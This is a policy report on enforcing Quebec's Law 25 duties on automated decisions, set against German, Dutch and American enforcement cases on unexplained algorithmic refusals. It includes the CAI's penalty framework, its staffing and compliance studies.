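A lender can be fined more easily for deleting a person's file too early than for refusing to explain what was in it, because Quebec's lists of administrative violations and penal offences both include unlawful destruction of personal information.

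### How large a penalty would be

The director of the surveillance department at the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) decides on administrative penalties, under the CAI's *Cadre général d'application des sanctions administratives pécuniaires* (2023). The director must first send the lender a notice of non-compliance and consider its reply. If the director then imposes a penalty, the lender has 30 days to ask a member of the oversight division to review it, and 30 days after the review decision to go to the Court of Québec.

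The framework starts from a base amount that depends on how serious the breach is.

| Category of breach | Base amount for an individual | Base amount for a company |
|---|---|---|
| A: minor, usually administrative, with little or no expected harm | $500 | $1,000 |
| B: moderate, with moderate expected harm | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| C: serious, with major expected harm | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| D: very serious, with harm that is major, real or irreparable | $5,000 | $15,000 |

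The director then raises or lowers the amount based on factors such as how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, how sensitive their information was, whether the company cooperated or compensated anyone, and what it can afford.

Suppose the lender's software refused 2,000 people and the lender sent none of them a notice. If the director put this in category B, the base amount would be $4,000, or $2 per person. The number of people would justify a higher penalty, but the framework has no formula for the increase, and the legal maximum is 2,500 times the base amount. It is also unclear from the framework whether 2,000 missing notices are one breach or 2,000. The director would probably treat them as one, since the number of people affected is already a factor in adjusting the amount.

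The lender can also offer the CAI an undertaking, a formal promise to fix the problem. If the CAI accepts it and the lender keeps its promise, the lender cannot receive an administrative penalty for those breaches. The CAI can attach conditions, including a payment. For a missing notice, the lender might only have to add two sentences to its refusal email. That change would help future applicants quickly, but such a light remedy gives a lender little reason to comply before the CAI contacts it.

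The CAI generally prefers prosecution for worse conduct, such as disobeying an order, obstructing an investigation, breaking the law deliberately or seriously harming vulnerable customers. It would be unlikely to prosecute a lender that left out the notice by mistake, but more likely to prosecute one that told its staff to pretend that loan officers made the decisions.

Someone would have to tell the CAI about that. The act allows anonymous complaints and forbids reprisals against people who complain in good faith. If the lender demotes or dismisses an employee who has complained, the act presumes a reprisal. These protections may matter more for section 12.1 than for other rules, because an employee, unlike an applicant, knows whether anyone reads the files.

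### Taking a refused explanation to the CAI's tribunal

The applicant may care more about getting an answer than about punishing the lender. She could use the CAI's adjudicative division to obtain the four figures and probably the 14 per cent estimate, but it is less certain that she could obtain the reasons and principal factors this way.

The division hears only disputes about access, correction and a few related matters. She could argue that section 12.1 is partly about access and correction, since it entitles her to know what information the lender used and to have it corrected. The structure of the act counts against this argument, because section 12.1 is among the rules on using information and the act has a separate division called "Access by persons concerned". *Pour mieux comprendre votre demande d'examen de mésentente* (2020), a guide for applicants from the Commission d'accès à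 l'information, describes the adjudicators' work as reviewing refusals to give access to, correct or destroy personal information. But it predates section 12.1, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a dispute about an explanation.

If she made a written access request along with her request for an explanation, and the lender refused it or did not answer in time, she has 30 days to apply to the adjudicators. The lender must then keep the information she asked for until she has exhausted her remedies, even if the normal one-year period ends first. She can also complain to the oversight division about the missing reasons.

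The applicant could wait more than a year for a decision. The Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) told a National Assembly committee in May that cases decided without a postponement between April 2025 and February 2026 took an average of 433 days. Four-fifths of them took between one and two years. With a postponement, the average was 670 days. These figures cover all the adjudicators' cases, including disputes over government documents. If the applicant applied on 1 April 2027 and her case took 433 days, she would have a decision in June 2028, fifteen months after the lender refused her.

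Many people settle instead. The CAI closed 3,188 of these cases in 2025–26, 1,520 of them through mediation. Mediation files took an average of 305 days.

### Weaker sanctions for public bodies

A student refused a bursary by a public body's software has the same rights under section 65.2 of the Access Act as people have in the private sector, but the body faces lighter penalties. Administrative penalties apply only in the private sector, according to CNW's *Loi 25 sur la protection des renseignements personnels des citoyens du Québec*. The Access Act does have penal fines, but the maximum for an organisation is $150,000, while the private-sector maximum is at least $25 million.

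The student can still complain to the CAI, which can investigate the public body. In December 2025, for example, the CAI recommended that the city of Laval collect less personal information when checking the criminal records of people it planned to hire. The student can also seek access to her personal information through the CAI's adjudicators.

One argument for this difference is that taxpayers ultimately pay a public body's fine. Public managers may also care more about public criticism than about a fine that someone else pays. On the other hand, a student cannot apply to another government the way a rejected borrower can try another lender.

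### The record up to March 2026

The CAI told the committee that it had imposed no administrative penalties and no penal fines in the 2025–26 fiscal year. In a letter of 9 January, the Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) had already written that it had imposed no penalty up to that day. Administrative penalties had been available for more than two years by then. The letter answered a question about data breaches, but the statement is not limited to them.

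These figures do not cover any penalty imposed after March 2026. Neither the CAI nor a court appears to have published a decision interpreting section 12.1 or 65.2.

The CAI received 863 complaints from April 2025 to February 2026. The examples of complaint subjects it gave the committee included access to personal information and its collection, use, communication and retention, but not automated decisions. However, the list was not complete, and the CAI could have recorded a complaint about an automated refusal under "use".

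The CAI also reported ten investigations for the year, seven of which followed complaints. None was listed as concerning automated decisions. The closest concerned a biometric system for identifying people on a list. Section 12.1 could apply if such a system turned people away without an employee's involvement, but the CAI's description mentions only collection and consent. The CAI closed the case with a reminder to comply.

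That was the most common outcome:

| Result | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Closed with a reminder to comply | 5 |
| Closed without a reminder | 2 |
| Order | 1 |
| Recommendation | 1 |
| Joint report with other Canadian regulators, on TikTok | 1 |

The one order shows that the CAI can change a company's behaviour without a fine. Crane Supply had cameras filming inside the cabs of its delivery trucks. On 20 May 2025 the CAI ordered it to stop filming there or keep only a limited number of seconds before and after an incident. The company also had to stop recording once the engine was off and destroy footage that went beyond a serious incident. It complied. An order to put a notice in every automated refusal would be easier to follow and to check.

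### Four investigators

The CAI had four people working full time on investigations in 2025–26, and Quebec had 1,024,273 businesses in December 2025. At ten investigations a year, the CAI would need more than a thousand years to investigate 1% of them.

In March 2021, before the reform passed, Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, asked the government for about $12.4 million more a year and 118 additional staff. The government told it to ask for less, so it requested $9.2 million and 79 staff. In 2022 it received $19.5 million over five years, an average of $3.9 million a year, and permission to fill 41 positions.

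The CAI's workload then grew faster than it had predicted. Between 2021–22 and 2025–26, annual complaints rose by 414 per cent and data breach notices by 478 per cent. Over roughly the same period, the CAI's authorised staff rose by 26 per cent, from 73 full-time positions to 92.

Government spending restrictions also reduced the number of people the CAI was allowed to employ, so it expected to finish 2025–26 with a surplus of about $634,000. A larger budget would therefore not be enough without permission to hire.

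More staff would not necessarily have led to penalties under section 12.1. The CAI might have assigned them to data breaches, which put many people at risk at once and which companies have to report, whereas nobody has to report a missing notice.

### What the absence of cases can and cannot show

The CAI's complaint statistics are poor evidence of whether businesses comply. If no online lender in Quebec sent a proper notice, few customers would complain about it, because they would not know that software had refused them. Complaints could be about as rare if every lender sent one.

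Several other explanations are possible. Most small businesses probably make no fully automated decisions about anyone. Some larger ones may have added an employee to the process, with or without a real say in the decision, and concluded that section 12.1 no longer applies. Some people may have complained and received an answer before the CAI opened an investigation.

Official data do not help to choose between these. Members of the committee asked how many businesses had met their obligations under Law 25, and the CAI replied with the total number of businesses in Quebec. It said it had no data on whether public bodies complied. It could report that 2,560 public bodies had named someone responsible for access and privacy, but that is much easier than explaining a decision.

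Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, might learn more about some companies. In July 2025 it published a draft guideline on AI for insurers, financial cooperatives, trust companies and deposit-taking institutions. The guideline would not cover an online lender that takes no deposits.

No company was penalized for breaking section 12.1 in the period covered. That probably weakens the threat of enforcement, since a compliance officer who asks for money to build an explanation system cannot point to a competitor that the CAI has fined. It also leaves businesses without an official example of an adequate notice or explanation. Antoine Guilmain, the Montréal lawyer who thinks Law 25 has changed little, may be right about section 12.1, but the record does not prove it.

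The CAI could find out quite cheaply whether lenders send the required notices. It can demand documents from anyone to check compliance, and refusing is an offence. It could ask 50 online lenders for their standard refusal emails, the number of applications each refused last year, and how many of those an employee had read first. Comparing the emails with the numbers would show how many lenders owed notices and did not send them. Testing explanations would take longer, because investigators would need real requests and the lenders' replies. A business survey would be less reliable than either method, since a lender that has misunderstood "exclusively" would answer in good faith that it complies.

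### What the CAI wants to change

The five-year report that reached the National Assembly in June 2026 contains 74 recommendations. Three of them bear directly on enforcing section 12.1.

The Commission d'accès à l'information wants it to be clear that administrative penalties apply only to objective breaches, which it can prove without a subjective judgement. It would remove penalties that depend on such a judgement and add some objective breaches to the list. A missing notice is an objective breach, because an investigator only has to read the email. Failing to answer a request by a deadline would also be one, if the legislature set a deadline. Judging whether an explanation names the principal factors clearly enough is much more subjective.

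This would make penalties quicker to impose and harder to challenge. It would also be fairer to businesses, which should not risk $10 million over a standard that nobody has defined. But a lender would then risk more by forgetting the notice than by sending a useless explanation. The legislature could reduce that problem by adding objective requirements for the explanation, such as stating the figures the lender used, naming at least two factors and saying whether each helped or hurt the applicant. An investigator could check all of these without understanding the model, but could not check whether the named factors were the ones that actually affected the decision.

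The proposed algorithmic impact analysis might help with that. It would accompany the privacy impact assessment for AI systems meant to make automated decisions about people. The Commission also wants these assessments to cover rights other than privacy, so the lender might have to check before launch whether penalising short employment puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage. A business that skipped a required privacy assessment could face a penalty.

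However, the proposal covers only AI systems, whereas section 12.1 also covers simple rules, such as refusing everyone with a score below 600. The public might not see the results either, because the Commission would have only some public bodies publish summaries of their privacy assessments, and organisations in general would only have to keep an internal register. The applicant could benefit from a better model without seeing the analysis, as long as the lender did the analysis honestly or feared that the CAI would ask for it.

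The Commission's third recommendation is that it receive enough money and staff. Because the Commission hears disputes in which the government is a party, it also wants the National Assembly's administrative office, rather than the government, to control its budget. Another proposal would end appeals of its adjudicators' decisions to the Court of Québec and leave only judicial review by the Superior Court. That could shorten a long dispute, but it would not reduce the 433 days before the adjudicators decide.

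The government does not have to accept any of this. Farmilo warned in *Quebec's access and privacy watchdog seeks a sweeping overhaul* that the report "may go nowhere fast". Under the act, a parliamentary committee has a year from the report's tabling, until June 2027, to consider whether to amend the private-sector law.

### Whether individual rights protect people enough

The Commission has doubts about the law's approach as well as its own resources. Quebec's privacy laws rest on principles that are more than 50 years old and treat privacy largely as a matter between one person and one organisation, in which the person receives information, consents or refuses, and exercises rights. The Commission doubts that this approach gives people satisfactory protection now that organisations infer so much about them, often without dealing with them directly. People cannot predict what organisations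 will infer, and the information they receive is often too poor to help them choose.

Suppose a lender subject to section 12.1 refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of wrong data. If 60 people ask for an explanation, and they are no more likely than the others to have errors in their files, only three of the 50 will have asked. Those three must still spot the mistake and persuade someone to correct it. The other 47 are still refused loans, even though the lender has followed every step of the procedure.

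Nor would one applicant's explanation show whether the lender refuses immigrants more often than other people with similar finances.

The Commission adds that procedural rules can heavily burden harmless practices while allowing risky ones that follow the procedure. Section 12.1 has this weakness because, as written, it imposes the same duties on a business whether its automated system refuses a mortgage or grants a $5 discount.

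Much of this criticism concerns consent, but section 12.1 does not depend on consent. Someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to read an explanation than someone who clicks "accept" on a privacy policy to get to a website, and she knows things about her own life that the lender does not. People who suspect an error are also more likely to ask for an explanation, so the true number in the example would probably be higher than three. If one of them finds that a credit bureau has mixed up two customers, the lender may then check other files.

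The duty can affect a lender even when nobody requests an explanation. A lender that may have to name the principal factors in any refusal needs a way to calculate them, and doing so may reveal that its model relies on something foolish. The duty has this effect only if the lender expects requests and expects consequences for a bad answer. Quebec's record so far gives lenders little reason to expect either.

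The alternatives also have drawbacks. The Commission suggests that a public debate consider explicit bans on some practices, collective management of data, and controls on technologies before organisations use them, partly modelled on product safety law. A required test before launch could protect all 50 people in the example, including those who never complain. But a ban that is too broad could stop quick, accurate decisions that many borrowers prefer, and the CAI would have to hire investigators who understand credit models to carry out advance checks.

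Testing a system before launch works better when combined with explanations and human review. Tests are better suited to finding errors that affect whole groups, while explanations and human review can deal with facts that no test would include, such as why the Montréal applicant left her last job. The Commission points out that Law 25 has been fully in force for only a few years, which is too short a time to measure all its effects.

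## Enforcement and compliance in Europe and the United States

Regulators in Berlin and Hamburg have each fined a company for failing to explain automated refusals. Quebec's CAI had not issued such a fine by March 2026. Dutch courts have ordered Uber to explain why it cut off drivers, and American regulators have penalised lenders for false or incomplete notices. But researchers who measured how often organisations comply have mostly found poor compliance.

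### Unexplained credit card refusals in Germany

A Berlin bank's software rejected a man's credit card application without giving a specific reason. The decision used the income and occupation he had reported, along with information from outside sources. He had a good SCHUFA credit score and a high, regular income, so he asked the bank why it had refused him. The bank described its scoring method in general terms but would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk.

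He complained to the city's data protection authority, BlnBDI, which fined the bank €300,000 in 2023. According to its *Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit Jahresbericht 2023*, the bank had breached the GDPR's general duty of transparency, the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the right to contest an automated decision. The last breach followed from the other two, since the customer could not sensibly contest a refusal without knowing the grounds for it.

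BlnBDI expects a bank to tell a rejected customer what data it used, which factors decided the outcome, and how its criteria applied to him. That is close to what section 12.1 requires. When setting the fine, the authority considered the bank's high turnover and the fact that it had deliberately designed its process this way. It reduced the fine because the bank had admitted the breach and begun to fix it. The bank accepted and paid the fine, according to dpa's *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024). The authority did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies it in the entry *Deutsche Kreditbank*.

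The Hamburg case was similar but involved several customers. A financial company's software had refused them credit cards although their credit was good, and when they asked why, the company's answers were too general to explain the refusals. The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined the company €492,000, which the company accepted.

The company also worked with the regulator on new wording for its refusals. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* explains that the wording was meant to help applicants understand the decision while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. This cooperation reduced the fine considerably. It may also help other applicants more than the fine does, because the company now has explanations that a regulator helped to write.

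Fines like these are rare. In 2023 the Berlin authority received 5,537 complaints and requests for advice and issued 139 warnings and two orders, according to BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). But the bank's €300,000 fine was more than half of the €549,410 in fines the authority imposed that year. The Hamburg fine was nearly two-thirds of that authority's total for the first nine months of 2025. Both regulators evidently considered unexplained refusals serious.

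The customers in both cities had good credit, which gave them a reason to doubt the refusal. The Montréal applicant has a weaker record, so if her lender refused her because of a mistake in its data, she would probably assume the refusal was correct.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court instead of to a regulator. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation. The drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud lost their case because the court accepted that Uber's employees had taken part in those decisions.

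The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It examined what Uber's employees had done and found that their reviews were only symbolic, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports. It also rejected Uber's trade secrets argument. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had not argued that protecting its secrets required withholding everything. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers.

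In related rulings that day, the court gave drivers for both companies broader access, covering their personal data and meaningful information about the logic of systems that match drivers with passengers, detect fraud and set prices, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*.

After the drivers won, the District Court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of them, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court was satisfied with what Uber had told a third driver.

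Uber owed the penalties to the drivers, not the state. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to serve its business interests. The union is a party to the dispute, but nearly five months of daily penalties suggest that Uber preferred to pay rather than provide the explanation, or found it very hard to provide.

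### The Dutch fine and other recent decisions

The Dutch regulator's €824,990,000 fine on Uber came from a separate complaint, which a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The same complaint also led to a €10 million fine in December 2023 for not properly informing drivers, according to CNIL, and a €290 million fine in 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

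The 2026 fine was for two breaches by Uber between 2018 and 2022. The company made decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it did not adequately tell drivers about them. The European Data Protection Board lists the legal basis as Article 22 and Article 13, which covers the information an organisation must give people when it collects their data. Rijo notes that the decision does not say how much of the fine is for each breach. Unlike the German fines, this one was not for refusing to answer an individual's question.

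Uber calls the fine disproportionate. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber argues few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and suspensions for suspected fraud. A Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action seeking compensation for drivers.

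The regulator says that Uber has since stopped the conduct, but the appeal could take years. Rijo reports that a May 2026 analysis found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. The German companies, by contrast, accepted their much smaller fines and changed their procedures.

The Dutch fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover. Quebec's private-sector act allows administrative penalties of up to 2 per cent, so a low maximum does not explain the lack of penalties in Quebec.

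Other European decisions have dealt with credit checks. In September 2025 the Austrian regulator ruled that the credit agency KSV1870 had used unlawful automated scoring. The privacy group noyb had complained thirteen months earlier on behalf of a customer rejected by an energy supplier. The regulator restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose information, as PPC Land reported. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

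### American penalties for bad notices

American regulators can penalize a company for a defective notice without proving that a machine made the decision. In 2015 the phone company Sprint agreed to pay $2.95 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Sprint had put customers with weaker credit on a programme that cost an extra $7.99 a month. Its notices left out required information, and some came too late for customers to leave without paying a fee.

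In a worse case, which involved people rather than software, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Citibank in November 2023 to pay $25.9 million because its employees had singled out credit card applicants with Armenian-sounding surnames and invented other reasons for refusing them. About $1.4 million was for the applicants and the rest was a penalty. The duty to give reasons was meant to prevent such concealment, but a rejected applicant could not have discovered it from her own letter, because the false reason looked like a real one.

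The bureau has also found problems through examinations, without waiting for complaints. A January 2025 report described credit card lenders whose models used more than a thousand inputs and who had not done enough to make sure their stated reasons were accurate. Examiners told them to test their methods. Examinations are a good way to check explanations because an examiner can compare the letter with the model. But they depend on political support, and in April 2025 the bureau's leadership told staff to cut the number of examinations by half.

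States can act too. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One input to the underwriting was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. Campbell also alleged that some of Earnest's refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. The company admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and report to the state.

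The settlement does not show how much of Earnest's payment was for the allegations about its notices, because it also covered more serious allegations of discrimination. It does suggest that explanations and testing support each other, since a company that has never checked why its model refuses people will probably struggle to write accurate letters explaining those refusals.

A rejected applicant can also sue under ECOA for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But most courts have held that she cannot sue a lender under FCRA for a defective refusal notice, so she has to rely on regulators.

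Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California in January 2026, seeking to extend FCRA to hiring software. Eightfold's software scores candidates for large employers, and the applicants argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports or background checks. If a court agrees, an employer would have to give a candidate a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies that it gathers data on candidates from social media and says it uses what candidates and employers provide.

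The applicants' analogy is reasonable because Eightfold, like a credit bureau, assesses people for decisions that others make. However, the FCRA would give them the report but not the employer's reasons. A candidate could learn that she scored two out of five without learning why the employer had set its minimum at three.

Neither California's rules on automated decisions nor Colorado's new act has produced an enforcement action, because businesses do not have to comply until 1 January 2027.

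### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied American disclosure rule for automated decisions. Since July 2023, the city has enforced it against employers that use certain software to screen job candidates. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. The law does not require employers to explain rejections. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and can rise to $1,500 for later ones.

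*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. The researchers had 155 students examine the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one in twenty employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. An employer with no notice might use no such software, might think its recruiters have the final say, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these situations apart. Outsiders have the same problem judging compliance with Quebec's section 12.1.

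In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

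The difference between one and 17 matters for Quebec because investigators who checked lenders' refusal emails would miss most problems if they accepted each lender's own view of whether the law applied. The helpline result also suggests that complaints may be few partly because some people tried to complain and failed.

### What happens when people ask

According to Rijo, a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. That month, the regulator also consulted on a draft about explaining such decisions.

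People who ask companies for their personal data often get a poor answer. *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), by Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann, reports on three rounds of requests sent between 2015 and 2019 to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany. Depending on the round, 19 to 26 per cent of the vendors did not reply or could not be reached, and 15 to 53 per cent met the request. The success rate fell between the start of the GDPR and the final round. Copies of data should be easier to provide than an explanation.

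*An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (2020), by Jacob Dexe, Jonas Ledendal and Ulrik Franke, examined how seven insurers responded when customers asked how their premiums were set. Together, the insurers held 90 to 95 per cent of the Swedish home insurance market. Their answers ranged from lists of factors to worked examples, and at least three probably came too late. In a 2022 study, Dexe and other colleagues had volunteers send similar requests to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and again found gaps in the answers.

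An insurer could argue that it doesn't have to explain its logic because a home insurance premium is not a decision with significant effects. The studies also predate the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and insurers may answer better now. Even so, the companies studied had legal departments and stable pricing rules, and a small online lender would probably find it harder to explain its logic.

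### Why some duties were enforced

The table compares the cases in which a regulator or court acted on missing or false information about a decision.

| Case | Who brought it | Amount | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin bank | One customer complained | €300,000 | Bank changed its process |
| Hamburg financial company | Several customers complained | €492,000 | New wording for refusals |
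| Uber, Amsterdam courts | Drivers, with a union and a campaign group | €584,000 by October 2023 | One adequate explanation, two still owed |
| Uber, Dutch regulator | A human rights group for over 170 drivers | €824,990,000, under appeal | Uber stopped the conduct |
| Citibank | Federal regulator | $25.9 million | Compensation for applicants |
| Earnest | State attorney general | $2.5 million | Model testing and reports to the state |

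A standard form seems to help regulators recognise a bad notice, but it does little about missing ones. American lenders have a model notice with sample reasons, so a regulator can see at once if a letter gives none. New York City also specifies what employers must publish, but few of the employers in the study had published it.

Sector supervisors such as bank examiners can find those missing notices because they can inspect a lender's files without a complaint. Enforcement is also possible without a sector supervisor. General privacy regulators imposed the German fines after ordinary customers complained, and no campaign group had to organise the claims.

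Organised claimants mattered more in the Uber cases. A single driver could hardly have paid for years of litigation in a foreign country, and the complaint by the French human rights group gave the regulator evidence from many people. Online borrowers may need to organise in a similar way when each person's loss is small.

Whether the law directly penalizes a failure to explain also seems to matter. The Berlin authority could fine the bank for breaching the right to information, but it is uncertain whether Quebec's administrative penalty covers a failure to explain. Even a direct penalty does not guarantee an answer, as the two Uber drivers found.

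These cases are fairly weak evidence about causes because they are few, they come from different legal systems, and several of the possible causes overlap. Published cases also overrepresent regulators that act and companies that get caught. Nobody has counted how many unexplained refusals went unpunished in Berlin or Hamburg, so the fines there do not show that German banks comply better than Quebec lenders.

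The New York findings more strongly support a narrower conclusion, that very few violations will come to light if companies decide for themselves whether a disclosure rule applies and the regulator mostly waits for complaints. Quebec's rules currently work much the same way. A better test would be to send the same request for an explanation to comparable lenders in Montréal, Berlin and Boston, and have someone with access to their models check the answers.
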